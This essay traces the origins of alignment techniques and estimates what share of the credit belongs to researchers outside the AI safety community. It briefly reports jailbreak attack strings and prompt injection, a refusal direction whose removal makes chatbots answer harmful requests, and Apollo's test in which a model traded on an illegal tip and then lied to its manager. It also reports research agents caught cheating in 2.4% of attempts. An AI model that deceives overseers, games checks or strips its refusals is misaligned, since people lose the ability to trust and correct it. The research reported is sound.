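In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, published a way to rank things that people compare in pairs, such as foods in a taste test. Each item i has a positive strength pᵢ, and

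P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

An item with strength 3 should therefore beat an item with strength 1 three times out of four. Nobody can observe the strengths, so statisticians look for the values that make the recorded results most likely. Writing each strength as e^r gives the formula that reward models use today. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had described the same model in 1929 for ranking chess players.

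Preference training also needed the idea that a machine can learn its goal from people. Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng, both at Berkeley, published algorithms for it in 2000. These algorithms infer from an expert's behaviour what reward the expert seems to be pursuing. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020), Ng and Russell thought a reward was a more robust definition of a task than a rule for what to do in each situation. Russell later founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but this step counts as coming from outside the safety community because no organised one existed in 1998.

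It's debatable whether preference training developed from inverse reinforcement learning. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) describes learning from human feedback as building on it, and *Defining Problem from Solutions* (2024) calls learning from human feedback a variant of it. But the people who developed preference training presented it as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning for tasks that nobody can demonstrate.

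In 2008, Brad Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a program act and scores its actions. The program learns to predict the scores and picks actions that should score well. Knox and Stone wanted to let people without programming skills teach machines.

In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, who worked at French public research institutes, replaced scores with rankings. They had swarms of robots in mind. When the goal is something the whole swarm does together, it is hard to write a reward for a single robot or to show it what to do, but an expert can still say which of two performances looked better. The robot demonstrates a behaviour, the expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the software updates its model of the expert's preferences and picks a new behaviour to try. In two simulated tests, one on cancer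 treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy. The same year, Aaron Wilson and colleagues at Oregon State University trained software on comparisons of short stretches of behaviour.

The safety community's part in this history began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. They reasoned that letting people communicate complex goals to reinforcement learning systems would make the systems useful for more tasks. It would also help with the worry that AI systems might pursue the wrong objectives, for which they cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

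Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as Akrour's and that their way of asking for feedback closely followed Wilson's. Their main contribution was scale. Akrour and colleagues had assumed that the reward was a simple weighted sum of features, whereas Christiano and colleagues used deep neural networks to learn both the reward and the behaviour. People compared clips one or two seconds long, which let the team collect about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group for less than ten times the human effort. In the tests on simulated robots, people made 700 comparisons per task. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody knew how to write a reward.

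They also changed Bradley and Terry's formula to allow for careless judges, by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. The model then predicts that a person will prefer a clip at most 95% of the time, however large its lead over the other.

OpenAI researchers moved the method to language models in 2019, and said they wanted to bring safety techniques closer to machines that talk with people. The chatbot's training now maximised

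r(answer) − β × (distance from the original model),

where the distance measures how differently the two models would answer and β sets how much it matters. Without this penalty, a chatbot can drift into strange text that happens to score well. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT combined the method with an earlier stage in which the model imitates good answers. According to Lambert, its reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts. OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year as a product of the same methods.

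Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023, removed the reward model. They wanted something simpler and more stable than reinforcement learning. Their derivation starts from the penalised objective above. If π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, the best possible chatbot gives it a probability π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

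r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant.

Bradley and Terry's formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Developers can therefore adjust the chatbot itself until these probabilities fit people's choices. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made answer A ten times as likely as before and answer B a tenth as likely. The formula gives a 61% chance that a person prefers A.

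Lambert lists Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the models trained with DPO, while NVIDIA's models use reinforcement learning with feedback from both people and AI. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 28% of the methods the agents devised used preference optimisation.

Histories that start from alignment's best-known papers can miss the earlier steps. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They started with four papers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the oldest being the 2017 paper, and then collected papers that cited them. They noticed that the field had taken its view of preferences from economics, but a search limited to those four papers and later work citing them can't find the earlier work on robot swarms.

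### Imitation learning

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addressed a basic weakness of imitation. After one mistake, a program that copies a driver may be somewhere the driver never went, where it is more likely to make another. If the program errs with probability ε in situations the driver encountered, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. At an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 mistakes over 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

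Their remedy, DAgger, lets the program drive, records the situations it gets into, and has the expert say what to do in each. The program then retrains on all the examples so far and drives again. Under suitable conditions, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T². Ross and colleagues worked at Carnegie Mellon University, two of them in its Robotics Institute, and wanted better controllers for complex robots. They tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting recognition.

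The same idea now appears in on-policy distillation, in which one language model teaches another. The student writes an answer, and at each word the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next word, so the student gets corrections for its own mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), from Google DeepMind, is an early example. Its references include a version of DAgger from a robotics conference and *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*. *UOPD* (2026), which applies distillation to AI agents, cites DAgger itself and several of its variants. Lambert also explains on-policy distillation through DAgger, but warns that the mathematical guarantee doesn't transfer exactly to language models.

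The electronics company Xiaomi extended this to several teachers in its MiMo-V2-Flash model, which combined the skills of separately trained specialists. Kimi K3 has since used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Much of this training is for mathematics and coding, so it is a borderline case of alignment, but a student model can learn honesty from a teacher in the same way it learns arithmetic. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents produced to reduce sycophancy, 98% trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

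Generative adversarial imitation learning, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon developed at Stanford in 2016, had a less direct influence. One network is trained to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner gets a reward when the network mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. The reward therefore changes during training, as it does in preference training. Christiano and colleagues cited Ho and Ermon's success when they chose a type of learning algorithm that could handle a changing reward. Ermon later helped create DPO.

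### Adversarial training

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google, New York University and the University of Montreal were trying to understand neural networks when they found that changes too small for people to see could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. The next year, Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues at Google found a fast way to produce such altered pictures, which made it practical to train classifiers on them.

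Aleksander Madry's group at MIT gave adversarial training its standard form in 2017. Training looks for the network settings θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average of [maximum over δ: loss(θ, x + δ, y)],

where x is a picture, y its correct label and δ any change small enough to be allowed. An attacker finds the worst change to each picture, and the network then learns to classify the changed picture correctly. The group wanted classifiers that people could rely on in uses such as driving and security. Madry led OpenAI's Preparedness team from 2023, so this is another step that a search by later employer would put on the wrong side.

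Text is harder to attack than images, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used one language model to write questions that drew harmful answers from another. In 2023, a team from Carnegie Mellon, the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere automated a stronger attack, using software to search for strings of text that made a chatbot comply with a harmful request when added to it. In 2024, a team led from the Center for AI Safety and the University of Illinois trained a model against such attacks as part of the HarmBench project. All three count as work from inside the AI safety community.

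Developers now use related training against prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ignore such instructions, according to the product's 2025 system card, a safety document. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 41% of the methods included attacks like these in the training examples.

### Interpretability tools

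Sparse autoencoders come from an attempt to explain vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field, psychologists at Cornell, looked for a set of patterns they could combine, a few at a time, to rebuild any small patch of a natural photograph. The patterns they found resembled those that cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to.

A sparse autoencoder applies this to a network's internal activity x. It turns x into a long list of feature strengths f, rebuilds an approximation x̂ from them, and learns by minimising

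|x − x̂|² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.

A sparse autoencoder is usually trained with one penalty for poor reconstruction and another for using many features. In 2013, Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey at the University of Toronto published a version for image recognition that keeps only the k strongest features. In 2023, Anthropic and a separate group of safety researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate the overlapping concepts in language models. Anthropic applied them to one of its commercial chatbots in 2024. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it described using them to study whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

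Probes are simpler. A researcher records a network's activity on examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activity. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio used linear probes at the University of Montreal in 2016 to understand what each layer of a network represents. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning at Stanford used a related method in 2019 to find grammatical structure in language models.

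Safety researchers went from reading such information to changing it. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues, in a project from the MATS training programme, found a direction in chatbots' internal activity that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Chen and colleagues report that 24% of their agents' methods steered a model's behaviour through its internal activity, and that the methods against jailbreaks edited the same direction.

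### Techniques that began inside the safety community

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate at OpenAI in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person judges which is right. They hoped that a person could spot the flaw in an argument once an opponent pointed it out, even when the question was too hard for the person to answer alone. They wanted a way to supervise systems that know more than people do, but the theory came from outside the AI safety community. Irving and colleagues compared debate with interactive proofs, which computer scientists had studied since the 1980s to find out what a limited judge can learn from a much more powerful prover. None of the recipes described above has a debate stage, so the count below excludes debate.

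Constitutional AI is much more widely used. Anthropic published it in 2022 as a way to make a model harmless with less human labelling. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the improved versions. An AI system then compares pairs of answers under the same principles, and its choices train a reward model, which still uses Bradley and Terry's formula. Lambert credits Constitutional AI with starting the wider practice of training on AI feedback. A human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent, so teams with no particular interest in safety had a good reason to adopt AI feedback.

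Tests for deceptive behaviour also began mostly inside the AI safety community. In 2023, Apollo Research put a language model in charge of simulated share trading and gave it an illegal tip. The model sometimes traded on the tip and then lied to its manager about why. The MASK benchmark, released in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, distinguishes lying from error by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states when asked for them.

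Preference training also spread into ordinary products. Lambert notes that companies such as Midjourney show people several pictures and use their choices to improve the image generator. The method also returned to robotics. In 2021, Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley extended the 2017 work so that simulated robots could learn from fewer human comparisons. Lambert, who has a doctorate in robotics, moved to preference training soon after ChatGPT came out.

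### Counting the steps

The table lists 27 steps in the development of seven techniques. An asterisk marks a decisive step, one that either supplied a technique's central mechanism or did the most to bring it into its present use.

| Technique | Date and step | Where the authors worked | What they wanted | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 1952: paired comparisons | Virginia Polytechnic Institute | Ranking items | Outside |
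| | 1998–2000: inverse reinforcement learning | Berkeley | Inferring goals from behaviour | Outside |
| | 2008: TAMER | Texas | Teaching without programming | Outside |
| | 2012*: learning from rankings | French institutes; Oregon State | Learning without a written reward | Outside |
| | 2017*: deep networks | OpenAI, DeepMind | Communicating goals, avoiding misalignment | Inside |
| | 2019: language models | OpenAI | Safety methods for language | Inside |
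| | 2022: InstructGPT | OpenAI | Models that follow users' intent | Inside |
| | 2023: DPO | Stanford | Simpler training | Outside |
| On-policy distillation | 2010*: DAgger | Carnegie Mellon | Reliable robot control | Outside |
| | 2023*: language models | Google DeepMind | Better small models | Outside |
| | 2025–26: several teachers | Xiaomi | Combining skills | Outside |
| Adversarial training | 2013: adversarial examples | Google and others | Understanding networks | Outside |
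| | 2014: fast attacks | Google | Explaining and reducing errors | Outside |
| | 2017*: worst-case training | MIT | Reliable classifiers | Outside |
| | 2022: models that attack models | DeepMind and others | Finding harmful answers | Inside |
| | 2023: automated attack strings | Carnegie Mellon, Center for AI Safety | Testing safeguards | Inside |
| | 2024*: training against them | Center for AI Safety, Illinois | Robust refusals | Inside |
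| Sparse autoencoders | 1996*: sparse coding | Cornell | Explaining vision | Outside |
| | 2013: k strongest features | Toronto | Recognising images | Outside |
| | 2023*: language models | Anthropic; other safety researchers | Understanding models | Inside |
| | 2024: commercial chatbot | Anthropic | Scaling the method up | Inside |
| Probes and steering | 2016*: linear probes | Montreal | Understanding layers | Outside |
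| | 2019: grammar | Stanford | Testing knowledge of syntax | Outside |
| | 2024*: refusal direction | MATS and others | Understanding refusals | Inside |
| Constitutional AI | 2022*: AI feedback | Anthropic | Harmlessness with fewer labels | Inside |
| Deception tests | 2023*: share trading | Apollo Research | Demonstrating deception | Inside |
| | 2025: MASK | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | Separating lies from errors | Inside |

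Three ways of counting these steps give different outside shares of influence. In the last column, everyone at Google DeepMind counts as inside, which changes only the 2023 step in distillation.

| Steps counted | Outside | Total | Outside share | With all of Google DeepMind inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, equally | 15 | 27 | 56% | 52% |
| Decisive steps only | 6 | 12 | 50% | 42% |
| Last step of each technique | 2 | 7 | 29% | 29% |

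The share of steps credited to outsiders depends on which steps are counted, mainly because outsiders did the early work. They were responsible for all ten steps before 2017, but only 5 of the 17 since then (29%). Their share is therefore highest when every step is counted and lowest when only the last step is counted, since that leaves out the early work. Counting only the decisive steps gives a share in between, because in most of the techniques an outsider supplied the mechanism and a safety researcher applied it to chatbots.

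The seven techniques were hand-picked, so none of these percentages estimates the outside share for alignment as a whole. Leaving out the two techniques that began inside the AI safety community raises the three shares to 63%, 60% and 40%. Adding Zermelo's model, generative adversarial imitation and two further advances in inverse reinforcement learning, from 2004 and 2008, to the history would also raise the first share, from 56% to 61%.

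The last-step count is especially sensitive to coding choices. The last step listed for preference training is DPO, which came from outside the safety community, but many developers still use reinforcement learning with a reward model, for which the last step in the table is InstructGPT. Counting InstructGPT instead would halve the outside share of last steps to 14%. Choosing the decisive steps also takes judgement. Choosing the 2019 work on grammar over the refusal direction would raise the outside share of decisive steps to 58%. Nobody has independently coded these steps a second time, as a proper study would require.

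### When AI systems do the research

In August 2026, Chen and two colleagues, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and Berkeley, published a system designed to fix one alignment failure at a time in a small language model. It may show how future alignment techniques will be developed.

A run starts with a literature survey by four AI agents, called librarians. They search the web and read papers on general safety training, the particular failure, its causes and measurement, and recent related work. For each method, they write an entry with its main idea, its sources and instructions for reproducing it. Five other agents then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each reads the survey and the other agents' results, picks a method, and describes it in a short paper that cites at least five earlier works. The system locks this paper before the agent sees any results from its own method. A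 separate AI monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes, and the agent then trains the model for about 30 minutes.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures studied. They also did better than the ideas that 28 experienced safety researchers proposed for seven of the failures. The comparison favoured the agents because they could try about 150 methods, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of attempts.

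These records make origins easier to trace because software can log every page an agent opens and every piece of code it copies from another agent, while people rarely write down everything they read. The agents also cite their sources before they know the results, so they can't choose a more flattering account of a method's origins after it succeeds.

The published examples cite only work from the last few years. One survey entry recommends on-policy distillation for treating sycophancy without making a model forget other skills. Its three sources are all from 2025 or 2026 and don't include DAgger. A sample paper that uses DPO cites five works, none older than 2022, so the robotics research behind preference training is missing. An estimate based only on these citations would miss most of the early steps in the table that came from outside the AI safety community. Following the cited papers'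 own references would recover some of them.

The citations can also be wrong. The most successful method against deception extended earlier work on training a model to give consistent answers. The agent cited that work as a 2025 paper by Chua and Evans. A human researcher with a similar idea cited the same preprint as a 2024 paper by Chua and colleagues. The preprint's number confirms the 2024 date, and Evans is not one of its authors.

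Even when citations are accurate, there is more than one way to divide the credit. The same paper on deception cites seven works. Judging by where their authors worked, four of the seven (57%) came from outside the safety community, including a widely used method for fine-tuning models with little compute and a study of where networks store facts. But the agent describes itself as extending only one of the works, which came from safety researchers, so the outside share is zero if only that work counts.

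The agents can also use ideas they never look up, because the model behind them has already read much of the literature in training. One experiment hints at how much the survey adds. Without internet access, agents with a survey closed 29.4% of the gap between the untreated model's sycophancy scores and perfect scores, while agents without one closed 20.7%. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once for this comparison, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than these 8.7 percentage points.

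A larger experiment could give some agents a survey of only inside papers and others a survey that also includes outside papers. With enough runs, the difference between the two groups' results would measure what the outside papers add for agents that can look them up. It would probably understate the contribution of outside research, since all the agents would still have learned some of it in training.

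AI systems could also distort a simple count of papers. If each of the 1,601 methods from this one project counted as an inside paper in the conference tracker, the tracker's outside share would fall from 74% to 44%. The methods' reference lists would add at least 8,005 citations, many to the same few works, because the agents tended to settle on one kind of training for each failure. It would be better to count the project as one paper and analyse work by AI systems separately.

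## Turning the evidence into a share with an error range

Counts of papers and steps aren't enough to calculate the outside share of value, which also depends on how much outside work is worth compared with work from inside the safety community. So far people have mostly guessed. Some guesses matter much more than others, and data could replace a few of them.

### Leech's model

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, made the first explicit estimate in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020). Some widely quoted figures had helped persuade him that hardly anyone worked on AI safety. In 2017, for example, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated the number at fewer than 100. He came to think these figures were too low because they left out academics who work on related problems for other reasons.

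He put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, and multiplied it by the fraction of their work that is relevant to controlling very advanced AI:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the relevant fraction of all academic AI research.
- C is the fraction of AI research that aims at better capabilities.
- S is the fraction that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of systems like today's.
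- CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety.
- SL is the fraction of short-term safety research that also helps with very advanced AI.

Finally, he discounted outside work by 80%, so a unit of it counts for a fifth as much as a unit of work aimed directly at the problem.

Here is the calculation with illustrative inputs rather than Leech's own. Suppose there are 90,000 researchers, C is 0.8, CS is 0.05, S is 0.02 and SL is 0.1. SR is then 0.006, which makes 540 relevant researchers, or 108 after the discount. If 110 people work inside the safety community, outsiders contribute about half of all effort (108 out of 218).

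The 2% for S matches ETO's count of safety articles, but nobody has measured SL. If SL is 0.01, there are 54 relevant researchers, or about 11 after the discount, and the outside share falls to 9%.

Multiplying several guesses gives a very wide range. Suppose that three quantities could each be three times too high or too low: SL, the value of a unit of outside work, and the fraction of research that helps with short-term safety (C × CS + S). If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, they partly cancel, and the product of the three quantities could be wrong by a factor of about 6.7 (3^√3). The outside share could then be from 13% to 87%. If all three errors went in the same direction, it could be as low as 4% or as high as 96%.

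The size of the safety community is uncertain too. Leech found 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018 and knew of 37 who were full-time. Another list had 778 names, but many of those people were inactive or worked on other risks. With 108 outsiders, the outside share is 74% if the community has 37 members and 12% if it has 778.

Leech concluded that academics' contribution was at least the same order of magnitude as the safety community's. This made AI safety less neglected than it seemed, though probably not by enough to change its priority. He was confident that the academic contribution was notable, but not confident in any particular number, and he told readers not to trust the model's averages.

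He also tried to keep the estimate low. He left out companies and every academic field except computer science, and ignored universities' advantages in training people, influencing policy and getting public money. He counted safety researchers at universities, perhaps a third of the AI safety community, as insiders.

Some of his other warnings are harder to adjust for. Intellectual progress doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people, so 540 researchers may achieve much less than ten times what 54 would. If making today's systems safe and controlling very advanced ones are separate problems, most of the outside work is worth close to nothing. He also listed being a doctoral student as a conflict of interest.

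The inputs are also out of date. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety. With 600 insiders and the other inputs unchanged, the outside share falls to 15%. For the share to stay at half, the number of relevant outside researchers would need to have grown from 540 to 3,000. That is possible, since outsiders' safety papers in the conference tracker have multiplied much faster.

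Companies also matter more now. Leech assumed that they published about a tenth as much research as universities. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies produced 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 and academia 68.1%, so the ratio is closer to 17%. Adding companies in that proportion raises the outside share in the example only from 50% to 53%. But companies don't publish everything, and Transformer reports that they and non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done.

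The two headcounts also classify some people differently. Leech's example of outside work was Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which studied many relevant topics without mentioning alignment. The 2025 headcount lists the same centre as a safety organisation with 20 staff.

### How large the discount should be

Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who later co-founded Redwood Research, replied to Leech's post that the safety community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought the discount was probably larger than 80%.

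His figure makes the outside share 30%. If the 110 insiders in the example supply 70% of the value, the 540 relevant outsiders together supply as much as 110 × 30/70, or about 47, insiders would. Each outsider is therefore worth 0.087 of an insider, a discount of about 91%.

That result depends on SL. If SL is 0.01, there are only 54 relevant outsiders, and a 13% discount is enough to make them worth 47 insiders. The model multiplies SL by the value of a unit of outside work, so it can't distinguish a low SL from a high discount, and the same weakness may be counted twice. Leech relied on the overlap fractions to account for the difference that actually trying to solve the problem makes, and then applied the discount as well.

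Another reader thought that not knowing about the danger from advanced AI might make a researcher's work on a relevant topic only 10% less useful, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. With the illustrative inputs, this uncertainty covers most of the possible range:

| Discount | Outside share if SL = 0.01 | Outside share if SL = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 82% |
| 80% (Leech) | 9% | 50% |
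| 91% (implied by Shlegeris if SL = 0.1) | 4% | 31% |
| 98% | 1% | 9% |

Shlegeris's main argument for a large discount was that the core problems of alignment probably need focused attention, and people trying to do something else will rarely help much. For example, a roboticist can get a robot to follow instructions without asking whether a far more capable system would deceive the people supervising it.

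Shlegeris also thought Leech's examples supported a larger discount. Leech had listed academic contributions from about two decades, nine by Shlegeris's count, including inverse reinforcement learning, TAMER and adversarial training. He had then said that two pieces of work the safety community produced in a single year seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were just the ones he happened to know.

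Those academic contributions look better today than they did in 2020. Inverse reinforcement learning, TAMER and adversarial training were all steps toward techniques now in use, and outsiders supplied half of the decisive steps. This is evidence against a discount close to 100%, at least for problems that today's systems already have. It is much weaker evidence about the problems Shlegeris had in mind, which mostly concern systems that don't exist yet.

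A third reader argued that nearly all of the safety community's research helps safety more than capabilities, while most academic AI research is neutral or helps capabilities more. If faster progress in capabilities leaves less time to make AI safe, some outside work could have negative value, but a discount below 100% would still count it as positive.

The case for a small discount is mostly about how well universities do research. Leech pointed out that they have many more senior people to guide juniors, though Shlegeris doubted that most of them had useful ideas about long-term alignment. *The role of academia in AI safety* adds that publishing gives researchers the tight feedback they need, and that newcomers usually need expertise and a lot of effort to make important contributions.

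In his notes on the model, Leech also cited an analysis that credited university researchers with perhaps 80% of the insights behind AI's capabilities at the time. But many of those researchers were trying to make AI more capable. Their success suggests that academics could do a great deal for alignment if they worked on it, but it is little evidence of how much they contribute to alignment by accident.

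Much of this disagreement comes from using one discount for very different problems. One of Leech's readers was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics, and had to develop extra models to catch unusual images and check that each scan showed the right body part. Someone in that position has the same reason as a safety researcher to care whether a model works on unfamiliar data, so the discount for this kind of robustness may be close to zero. Few customers yet ask for a way to detect models that hide their goals, so outside work may help much less with that problem.

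The discount could also change over time. Another reader distinguished improving a whole field, through better tools and theory, from solving a particular problem in it. General improvements help a lot with the problem at first, but less as the field branches out, unless the problem becomes one of the field's own priorities. On this view, outside work deserves more credit for past progress than for future progress. Leech liked the idea of separating problems by how much indirect work helps, but worried that his model already had too many adjustable numbers.

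### Rating results instead of counting people

A headcount can't settle the discount, because it doesn't record what anyone achieved. Leech agreed with Shlegeris that weighting by value would be better, and said he had counted people because it was easier. A study that rates results could work like this:

1. Compile a list of alignment-relevant results and draw a random sample.
2. Ask several experts to rate each result's value from a description that leaves out names, employers and dates.
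3. Have other people code each result as inside or outside at the time of the work.
4. Divide the total value of the outside results by the total value of the whole sample.

This method calculates the discount from the sample instead of assuming one. If the average outside result is worth a quarter as much as the average inside result, the discount is 75%.

The list is hard to compile without favouring one side. *A genealogy of AI safety* has a table of 323 documented events in 18 research directions, which would be a convenient starting point. But the events begin in 2005, so a sample would leave out inverse reinforcement learning and the vision research behind sparse autoencoders. Researchers could correct for this by adding results nominated by specialists in robotics, vision and other outside fields.

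Raters also need to know what kind of value they are rating. Suppose a technique worth 100 units needed one step from outside the AI safety community and one from inside. The technique would not exist if either step were missing, so each step has a counterfactual contribution of 100 units, and the two add up to 200. If instead either group would have developed the whole technique without the other, each group has a counterfactual contribution of zero.

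The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging what each group adds across every order in which the groups could have arrived. It gives each group 50 units in both cases. Calculating shares requires values that add up to the total, so the Shapley value is better in principle, though harder to estimate.

### How well experts can rate research

Two small experiments suggest that rating research is hard even for people who know the work. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Nuño Sempere asked six researchers, including Leech, to compare 15 works, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Using software that showed two works at a time, they estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other.

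The researchers mostly agreed on the order but not on how much more valuable one work was than another. In one researcher's ratings, the most valuable work was worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable (5.1 orders of magnitude), while Leech's ratings spanned 12.6 orders of magnitude.

The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin, for example, rated one work as twice as valuable as a second, the second as 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third as twice as valuable as a fourth. Those ratings imply that the first work is 400 times as valuable as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times.

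*Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss, 2022) covers the statistics of turning comparisons like these into values. One simple method, suggested by a reader of Sempere's post, places the works on a logarithmic scale so that the gaps between them fit the stated ratios as closely as possible. For Yagudin's four comparisons, this makes the top work about 62 times as valuable as the bottom one. The result is closer to 33 than to 400 because the route that gives 400 passes through three uncertain comparisons.

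The outside share also depends on how the raters' answers are combined. Suppose one expert thinks an outside result is worth 1,000 times as much as an inside result, and another thinks the inside result is worth 10 times as much. The geometric mean of their ratios values the outside result at 10 times the inside one, for an outside share of 91%. Calculating each expert's outside share first and then averaging gives 54%. The geometric mean gives more weight to the expert with the more extreme ratio. Having each expert divide 100 points between the two results prevents this.

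The raters could see who had written each work. One of them, Linch Zhang, rated one of his own forum posts much higher than the others did, but his rating for another of his posts was at the lower end of the range. Hiding the names would at least make it harder for raters to act on self-interest.

Sempere's second experiment, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), was closer to what a study of alignment would need. Six researchers each used two methods to estimate the value of nine grants, with 90% confidence intervals. A researcher's two intervals for the same grant often didn't overlap. After an hour of discussion, the researchers mostly agreed.

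This agreement is only weak evidence of accuracy. The researchers may have learned relevant facts from one another, but may also have deferred to whoever sounded most certain. They had also all read Sempere's summaries of the grants, which included some of his opinions. A study should therefore collect independent ratings before any discussion, publish them, and report how much the discussion changed the outside share.

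Many of the researchers assigned most of the total value to a single grant, in one case 71%. If the value of alignment results were that concentrated, the outside share would be at least 71% or at most 29%, depending on whether the top result came from outside the AI safety community.

Sempere estimated that the exercise took 2.6 to 4.9 hours of work per grant. At that rate, rating 100 results would take about 260 to 490 hours, which is feasible for a research project. For important decisions, he recommended a slower approach that spells out each step by which a project is supposed to help.

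### Sampling error and the membership rule

Suppose that a random sample of 100 results contains 60 from outside. A standard formula for the 95% range, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share in the sample, n is the sample size and z is 1.96. With p = 0.6 and n = 100, the range is about 50% to 69%. Quadrupling the sample to 400 would narrow it to about 55% to 65%.

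This range is for a share in which every result counts equally. When results have different values, a sample contains less information than its size suggests. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the value of each result. If 95 of the 100 results are worth 1 unit each and five are worth 20 units each, the effective sample size is only 18. An outside share of value of 60% would then have a range of about 38% to 79%.

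A larger random sample would fix this, but it would take a lot of work. It takes less work to have experts nominate the results that could be very valuable, rate all of those, and randomly sample only the rest. The study is then certain to include any important result that someone nominated.

The range also leaves out disagreement about who counts as outside. Suppose 25 of the 40 inside results have only one tie to the safety community, such as one author with a grant from a safety donor. If a result needs more than one tie to count as inside, those 25 move outside and the outside share rises from 60% to 85%, well above the 69% at the top of the sampling range. A larger sample would not reveal this problem.

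The conference tracker has a similar weakness on a larger scale. If its 2,300 papers were a random sample, the margin of error on the 74% outside share would be less than 2 points. Allowing for forum posts or robotics papers changes the share by far more than that.

### Reporting a grid of answers

When several rules are defensible, researchers can calculate the outside share under every combination of them. Social scientists call this multiverse analysis. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe how it was applied to the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Researchers reran the original analysis with 1,728 combinations of choices and found that the result depended on decisions such as whether to exclude outliers. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) covers 960 combinations for a single study that used software to classify text.

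A small grid is enough to show the idea. This one extends the invented sample of 100 results, with 20 of the results now in use. It combines two membership rules, two relevance rules and two ways of weighting:

| | All results | Value of all results | Results in use | Value of results in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tie to the safety community | 60 | 60 | 12 | 30 |
| One tie | 25 | 90 | 6 | 60 |
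| Several ties | 15 | 150 | 2 | 30 |
| **Outside share if one tie makes a result inside** | 60% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| **Outside share if it takes several ties** | 85% | 50% | 90% | 75% |

The eight answers for the outside share range from 20% to 90%. Changing the membership rule moves the share by 25 to 50 points, and weighting by value moves it by 15 to 40. Counting only results in use changes it by at most 5 points in three of the four comparisons. Someone who wants to narrow the range should therefore work on the membership rule and the value ratings before arguing about which results are relevant.

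Each cell also needs its own sampling range. Only 20 results are in use, so the 60% in that column has a range of about 39% to 78%.

Linde and colleagues warn against treating the most common answer as the most likely to be right. How often an answer appears depends on which rules the researchers chose to include, and so does the average. If they added three slightly different lists of safety organisations, the employer rule's answer would become more common without becoming more likely to be right.

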